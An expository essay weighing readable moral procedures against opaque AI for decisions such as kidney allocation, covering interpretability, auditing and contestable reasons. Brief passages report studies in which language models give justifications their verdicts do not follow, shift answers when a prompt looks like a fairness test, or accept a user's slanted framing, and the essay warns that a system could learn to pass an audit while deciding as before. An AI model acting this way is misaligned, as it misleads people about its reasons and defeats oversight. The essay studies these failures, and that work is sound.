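In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built Horty's default rules into a software agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The usual way to make such an agent behave morally is to reward good outcomes and penalise bad ones, so that it settles moral conflicts by comparing total rewards. Dargasz's agent instead works out its obligations from rules that people can inspect.

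The test environment simulates a river crossed by a narrow bridge. The agent has to deliver a package to the other side. People move about, and some fall into the water, where they soon drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent can also push someone in by colliding with them on the bridge.

A reasoning unit holds the default rules and their priorities. One rule requires the agent to rescue anyone who is in the water, and another requires it not to push anyone who is on the bridge off it. Separate parts of the software carry out the obligations. A filter can block moves that risk a collision, and a neural network trained for rescues can interrupt the delivery and take over.

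The agent can start without all its rules. A *moral judge*, which in practice could be a group of people affected by the system, comments on the agent's actions. If the agent carries on with its delivery while someone drowns, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds that rule. The judge can also correct which obligation the agent puts first, for example when someone on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person.

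In the first experiments, the agent learned its reasons from this feedback and fulfilled the obligations it inferred. Dargasz also reports that a comparison with a reward-based agent supported the approach, but that the tests revealed limitations in the design and implementation. The judge was a set of rules in the software, so the results show that an agent can learn a moral procedure from a judge that already follows one. A particularist would want the test repeated with human judges, whose corrections might not fit any short list of rules.

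The conflict on the bridge would be a good place to start. Dargasz notes that people's intuitions about it can depend on how likely the agent is to push the person off, how badly that person would be hurt and whether waiting would still leave time for a rescue. A fixed priority between the two obligations leaves out all three. Someone could add a condition for each, but human judges might then object to the new rule in another case. How quickly such objections became rare would be some evidence about whether the list of conditions ends, at least for this conflict.

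## Arguments for and against readable moral procedures in AI

People might want AI systems to make moral decisions using a readable program even if no such program gives the right verdict in every case. A hospital could use a short program, a neural network or a language model to choose between kidney patients. All three might usually make the same choices, but what the hospital could tell a patient who asked about the decision would depend on which one it used.

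### What the hospital can tell a patient

Suppose the software gives the kidney to patient A, who would gain more years of life, and patient B asks why. If the software ran Ruth's priority order, the hospital can show B the line that decided her case. Ruth's program is an *interpretable model* because the steps B reads are the ones that produced the choice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models like this for important decisions instead of trying to explain models that nobody can read.

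If the software is a neural network, the hospital could give B a *post hoc explanation* by fitting a simpler model to the network's choices and basing the reason on that model. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Boris Babic and colleagues on the main weakness of this approach, which is that the opaque function still makes the decisions. Suppose the rule "choose whoever would gain more years" matches 95 of the network's last 100 choices. The rule can't explain the other five. Even in the 95, the network may have favoured patients for being younger, since younger patients usually have more years to gain. B would then get a reason that played no part in her case.

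A language model can write out its reasons for a choice, but the choice need not depend on them. People can also decide on a hunch and justify the decision later.

According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, approximate explanations can improve users' working knowledge of an opaque system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. A rule that is right 95 times out of 100 is very useful to a doctor who wants to know when to double-check the network, but much less useful to B, because she is contesting a single decision.

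Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that even simple algorithms can be very hard to inspect once they contain hundreds of rules. The argument for readable procedures therefore holds only for programs short enough to follow.

### Checking decisions that have no answer key

One argument for such programs starts from the difficulty of testing moral decisions:

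1. People should hand a decision to a system only if they can check that it decides well.
2. They can check its answers only where they know enough of the right answers.
3. In contested moral cases, they don't.
4. They therefore have to check how the system decides, which requires a procedure they can read.

The third premise is only partly true. Nearly everyone agrees about some pairs of kidney patients, and a system that got those pairs wrong would be bad, but procedures as different as Ruth's and Daniel's both get them right.

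One could also check whether a system is consistent, for instance by swapping the order of the options. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found that this check can mislead, because a model can become more consistent without getting better at moral judgment. They trained a small language model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, and rewarded it for arguments that the model itself judged to be good. Training reduced how often the model reversed its verdict when the options were swapped, from 14.3 to 6.6 percent on ambiguous dilemmas from another source. Yet its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables, a narrow test of moral judgment, fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent, and it became more likely to accept a user's slanted framing of a situation.

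Another objection to readable procedures is that people who disagree about cases may disagree just as much about clauses, so reading a program doesn't tell them whether it is right. But a single clause covers many cases. A committee that reads "ignore the number of dependents beyond the first" can debate it once and look for the cases where it seems worst. Without the clause, the committee would have to notice the pattern among hundreds of separate choices.

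### The cost in accuracy

Some writers on medicine think the demand for readable models is dangerous, because testing whether something works matters more than understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons had a clear theory of why removing as much breast tissue as possible should stop cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed it was false. On this view, a hospital that rejects an accurate system because nobody can read it will let patients die. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability against the charge that prioritising it may be a "lethal prejudice".

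Rudin's side denies that one usually has to choose between accuracy and readability. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) states that for high-stakes decisions one should always try to build an interpretable model as accurate as the opaque one, and adds that most people never try. Zerilli and colleagues hold that deep networks tend to outperform the more inspectable methods. Which side is right depends on the task. Readable models have done about as well as networks at choosing between patients when someone has already coded the facts about them, but nobody has a short program that can read a medical scan.

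The objection also assumes that a moral comparison has a correct answer. If a model predicts that a transplant will give patient A 20 more years, doctors can eventually find out how accurate such predictions are, but no follow-up study will show whether A's eight extra years relative to B should have outweighed B's two dependents. A hospital could therefore accept an opaque model for the medical prediction because of its good record, and still insist on a readable program for the moral comparison. This answers the charge about lives, because the hospital gives up no medical accuracy.

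### Reasons that people can contest

Patient B may want more than assurance that the system is good on average. When an institution makes a decision that seriously affects someone, it owes that person a reason they can understand. The reason must be one the decision was actually based on, because disputing any other would be pointless. An institution can't give such a reason when it relies on an opaque policy, so it shouldn't use one for decisions like B's.

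Zerilli and colleagues reply that human decision-makers can't supply one either. People often decide on impressions they are unaware of and then invent a justification. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young person than for someone unshaven and dishevelled, though presumably no loan officer would give that as the reason. If a hospital bans opaque software, the decision goes back to a committee of people whose brains are just as hard to inspect. The Psychologist reports a similar argument from researchers who think we delude ourselves about how well we understand human decision-makers. They object to stricter standards for algorithms that are inscrutable "yet more accurate", a condition that is hard to apply to B's case.

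According to Zerilli and colleagues, we ask people for explanations from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which treats someone as a rational agent and explains their actions by their beliefs and aims. They think we should ask the same of algorithms, and that details of an algorithm's internal workings often make an explanation less useful.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the Boeing 737 Max's stability system the wrong angle, and the system pushed the nose down. The intentional stance, which explains behavior in terms of beliefs and goals, would say that the system acted sensibly because it "believed" the plane was pointing too high. That explanation omits the fact investigators most needed to know, that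 the design relied heavily on one sensor. Engineers can examine and change such a design, but nobody can rewire a committee member's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for how algorithms decide and should, by default, hold them to a higher standard. They also mention that people have a right to privacy that machines lack, but they don't develop the point.

They add that the intentional stance doesn't work for some networks at all. A network that recognises dogs might rely on a combination of pixel values such as

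$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5},$$

which corresponds to no belief that anyone could put into words.

The plane crash shows that engineers need the design, but not that patients do. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, wants public agencies to keep the existing human standard, under which the agency gives reasons in ordinary language, answers questions about them and remains fully responsible. That might be enough for B, provided the reasons are the real ones. A short program makes it easier to guarantee that they are, because the line "prefer the patient who would gain more years" is both part of the design and a reason that B can dispute. B can also question a committee and appeal, which reduces the program's advantage. But one program may decide thousands of cases and repeat any fault across them, while the quirks of different committees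 partly cancel out.

### Finding and fixing a mistake

Any moral procedure will sometimes go wrong, and if particularists are right, revision can never fully prevent this. When one does, people have to find the fault and repair it without causing new ones. In a readable program, a fault in the judgment is in some clause, and people can edit that clause without changing the others.

A study by Rich Caruana and colleagues of models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die shows the appeal of readable procedures. The most accurate model, a neural network, ranked patients with asthma as safer than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Anyone who used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have turned away people who badly needed it. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change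 the weight on asthma. Seeing that weight would alert most people to the danger of using the model this way, even though one could argue that the network was right about who dies under the usual care and that the mistake would lie in using it to decide who needs that care.

The program inferred from Omar's choices begins by preferring any patient who has waited at least ten years. Suppose a committee objects that this gives kidneys to people who would gain only a year from them. It can replace the first line:

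```
if both years_gained >= 5: prefer reaches(years_waited, 10)
```

The committee can tell in advance that the only decisions that might change are those where exactly one patient has waited ten years and at least one patient would gain less than five. It can also see that, as a side effect, someone who has waited 12 years and would gain three will now lose to someone who has waited one year and would gain four, because the clause about years gained decides the case. After retraining a neural network, the committee could compare the old and new choices on past cases, but it would have no similar way to tell which decisions might change in cases that hadn't come up yet.

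#### People who know the rules

When people can read the rules, they can also work out what to say to benefit from them. If ten years on the waiting list gives a patient priority, doctors have a reason to register patients earlier than necessary. If one dependent counts as much as four, a patient with none has a strong reason to claim a cousin as a dependent. Published thresholds are especially easy to exploit because people can see exactly how much they need to lie. This harms those who report their circumstances honestly.

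Secrecy is a poor remedy for cheating, since staff learn the rules anyway and well-connected patients learn them from staff. Relying on facts that others can verify, such as the date dialysis began, is better. People can also game opaque systems by trying different wordings until they get the answer they want. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found that lines of reasoning that kept shifting between ethical theories were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasion as stable ones. Still, publishing the exact procedure probably makes cheating easier, and where nobody can verify the facts, that could be a good reason to keep some details private.

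#### A sound program and a wrong fact

A more serious problem arises when software also extracts the facts. Suppose a language model codes the facts in each patient's referral letter, and Omar's original program uses them to make the choice. Patient B's letter says she "lives alone with her late daughter's two boys". The model records that she lives alone and has no dependents.

| Step in the program | With the correct facts | With the misread fact |
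|---|---|---|
| Has either patient waited ten years? | No, go on | No, go on |
| Would both gain at least ten years? | Yes, 20 and 12 | Yes, 20 and 12 |
| Does only one have dependents? | Yes, choose B | No, go on |
| Who would gain more years? | Not reached | Choose A |

Every step in the last column follows correctly from the one before, but the result is wrong. Like the stability system on the Boeing, the program did what it was designed to do, but with a false input. A readable program could even make matters worse, because a decision that depended on an unreadable step would look rigorous. That step can also hide a moral judgment, such as whether the boys would still count as dependents at 17 and 19.

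The program at least requires the language model to record "dependents: 0". B would notice the error at once if the hospital showed her the record, though a clerk who had never met her probably wouldn't. The protection therefore comes from letting patients check their own facts, which a hospital could do under any system. A readable program also shows which facts matter, so B doesn't spend time correcting irrelevant ones, such as her weight. It doesn't help when the program has no place for a relevant fact.

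### Trusting a system that decides as people do

Keswani and colleagues' interviewees worried that an AI system wouldn't share their thought process. A shared thought process matters for trust because people can't foresee every case a system will meet, so its agreement with them on past cases gives them limited assurance about new ones. If the system also weighs things as they do, they have more reason to expect it to choose acceptably. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that a lack of transparency reduces trust in AI, and that people expect AI systems to justify moral decisions as fully as humans do.

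However, trust in a program is valuable only if the program deserves it. People might trust a program because it is familiar, even if it is familiar because it shares their prejudices. They might also read less critically after a few sensible clauses. The argument from trust therefore supports readable procedures only if people examine them. More practically, even an accurate system is no help if doctors refuse to use it, and Hatherley and colleagues point out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one.

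How much trust a system needs depends on its role. Blackman reviews the arguments about explanation in medicine and finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act on their own, but not against every opaque medical tool. A network that suggests a kidney recipient to a committee needs less scrutiny than one that assigns the kidney itself, as long as the committee doesn't simply approve whatever the network suggests.

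### Whether written reasoning is enough

Current language models can write several paragraphs of moral reasoning before they answer. If these paragraphs showed how a model reached its verdict, people could read them instead of a program and would not need to code features.

Developers can improve the content of a model's written reasoning. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) tested a prompt that makes a model list everyone with a stake in the outcome, consider consequences two steps ahead and say what it doesn't know before it chooses. The prompt cut the share of reasoning texts that mentioned at most one affected party from up to 31 percent to below 1 percent. The share that expressed no uncertainty fell from up to 72 percent to between 1 and 24 percent, depending on the model. The reasoning is more thorough as a result, but a model could list every stakeholder and still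 make the choice it would have made anyway.

Studies cast doubt on whether models' verdicts follow from their written reasons. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that some models justify their choices with lofty principles that the choices don't reflect, a mismatch it calls "moral decoupling". *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models' judgments of particular cases can differ from the abstract principles they endorse, and that their justifications can change depending on who the user seems to be. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), explicit deliberation made verdicts only slightly more stable.

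Huang and colleagues had three models judge about 1,200 situations each in four steps, and used another language model to score how far each step drew on five ethical theories. The leading theory changed from one step to the next in 55 to 58 percent of cases. However, the leading theory in a step most often received only about 35 of the 100 available points, so a small change of emphasis could count as a switch. In a separate experiment, making models stick to one theory lowered their accuracy from 60.8 to 53.4 percent, so drawing on several theories may be a good way to reason. The study does not establish whether the verdicts depended on any of the theories.

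A direct test is to change something that shouldn't matter according to the stated reasons and see whether the verdict changes. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, did this with 100 everyday dilemmas. The model either read a person's gender and ethnic or religious group as a plain label or had to work them out from a logic puzzle. Among cases in which a model had favoured the person without knowing their identity, the researchers counted how often learning it turned the verdict against the person. On average, this happened 4.4 percentage points more often with the puzzle than with the label. Changes in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points.

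Shafiei and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to respond cautiously when a prompt looks like a fairness test. The puzzles also made the task harder, which might have affected the verdicts, though the researchers argue that difficulty alone should have increased changes in both directions. Three models moved the other way. The result is relevant here because nearly all the models solved more than 93 percent of even the hard puzzles. They usually got the facts right but gave different verdicts depending on how the facts were presented. A program that received the same coded facts would have given the same verdict both times.

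Written reasoning can still reveal that a model misread a fact, for example if it states that B has no dependents, and it can suggest what to test. If a model writes that it chose B because of her dependents, a researcher can remove them from the description and ask again. If the model still chooses B, her dependents weren't necessary to the choice, although they might have been one of two sufficient reasons. After enough of these tests, the researcher could begin to write a program that describes the model's choices.

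### Auditing an AI system with fitted programs

Fitted programs can therefore be useful even if the AI system never runs one. A researcher can give the same cases to people and to the system, search the same programming language for programs that reproduce each set of choices, and compare the two sets of programs. The moral grammars project that the John Templeton Foundation describes has this aim.

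Suppose a hospital's language model agrees with its transplant committee on 95 of 100 pairs of patients. The programs that fit most committee members begin by ruling out anyone who would gain less than two years of life. The program that fits the language model lacks this clause and starts by considering dependents. Few patients in the 100 pairs would gain so little, so the difference hardly affects the agreement rate. A researcher then writes 40 new pairs in which one patient has children but would gain only a year. If the committee rejects these patients and the language model chooses them, the hospital has found a difference that was not apparent from the agreement rate.

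The study of grid puzzles by LeGris and colleagues is the closest to a working example, although it has no moral content. Their method found programs for roughly half to two-thirds of the wrong answers from two language models, one run at three levels of effort. People and machines both oversimplified the rules, but the details differed. Added arithmetic appeared in 10 to 16 percent of the programs for machine errors, compared with about 5 percent of those for human errors. Given only the programs for one human and one machine error on the same puzzle, a classifier could tell which was which about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by guessing. It was less accurate for the models that outperformed people. People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. Their success rates correlated at only about 0.3, while the models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49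 to 0.82.

In a moral audit, the researcher should ask whether the system differs from committee members more than they differ from one another. Two programs can look different and make the same choices, so the researcher should compare their decisions on new cases rather than their text. Shafiei and colleagues' results are a reason to present the same facts in several ways, including some that don't look like a test. If developers use the differences to retrain the system, they need to keep some cases back, or the system may learn to pass the audit while deciding as before elsewhere.

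The audit compares descriptions of behaviour, so a program that fits a language model's choices may not be the procedure the model actually uses, just as Omar's program may not be his. Researchers can at least look inside the language model, as Huang and colleagues did. They found internal patterns that tracked which ethical theory a reasoning step drew on. But when they altered the internal activity of two models, the link between consistency and accuracy grew stronger in one and vanished in the other.

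### From how people decide to how a system should decide

If an audit finds that the hospital's system decides exactly as its committee does, the system will have the committee's faults too. A program fitted faithfully to the decisions of the loan officer who favours well-groomed applicants will also favour them. If nobody coded grooming as a feature, the preference may show up as extra weight on income or address, where it is harder to recognise.

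Readable programs make it easy to delete an objectionable clause, but the data don't show which clauses are objectionable. Suppose a program fitted to a committee member gives lower priority to patients who drink heavily. Two people who agree completely about how the member decides can still disagree about whether this clause is a prejudice against people with an illness or a fair judgment about responsibility.

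Getting from "is" to "ought" takes a further premise, here that the system ought to decide as the committee does. There are at least two reasons to accept something like it. The people a policy affects may deserve a say in it, or careful people's judgments may be good evidence of what is right. These reasons support different models. The first suggests removing only those habits that people would themselves disown, such as favouring whoever appears on the left of the screen, because patients and the public have a right to a say whether or not they are good judges. The second suggests giving more weight to well-informed people and correcting their errors even when they don't see them as errors.

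It also matters whom the hospital asks. Keswani and colleagues cite one study in which kidney specialists put medical factors first and preferred to leave social factors to policymakers. They cite another in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public favoured significantly different policies for allocating organs.

A vote doesn't always settle such disagreements. Imagine a committee of three people with strict priority orders, one of whom puts years of life first, one dependents and one waiting time. They compare three patients:

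| Patient | Years gained | Dependents | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Third | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The committee prefers the second patient to the first, the first to the third, and the third to the second, each time by two votes to one. Each member has a clear ranking, but the committee's preferences form a cycle, as Daniel's did when he counted features. A system trained to predict the majority's choice between any two of these patients could be right every time and still have no way to choose when all three need the same kidney.

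The hospital could pick one member's program at random for each decision, which gives the members equal influence but makes a patient's chances depend on the draw. Or it could ask the members to agree on a single program before they see any patients. Comparing their three programs would help, because they would see that they already agree on which facts count and in which direction, and differ only about the order. They would still need a reason to put one fact first, which they can't get from their past choices.
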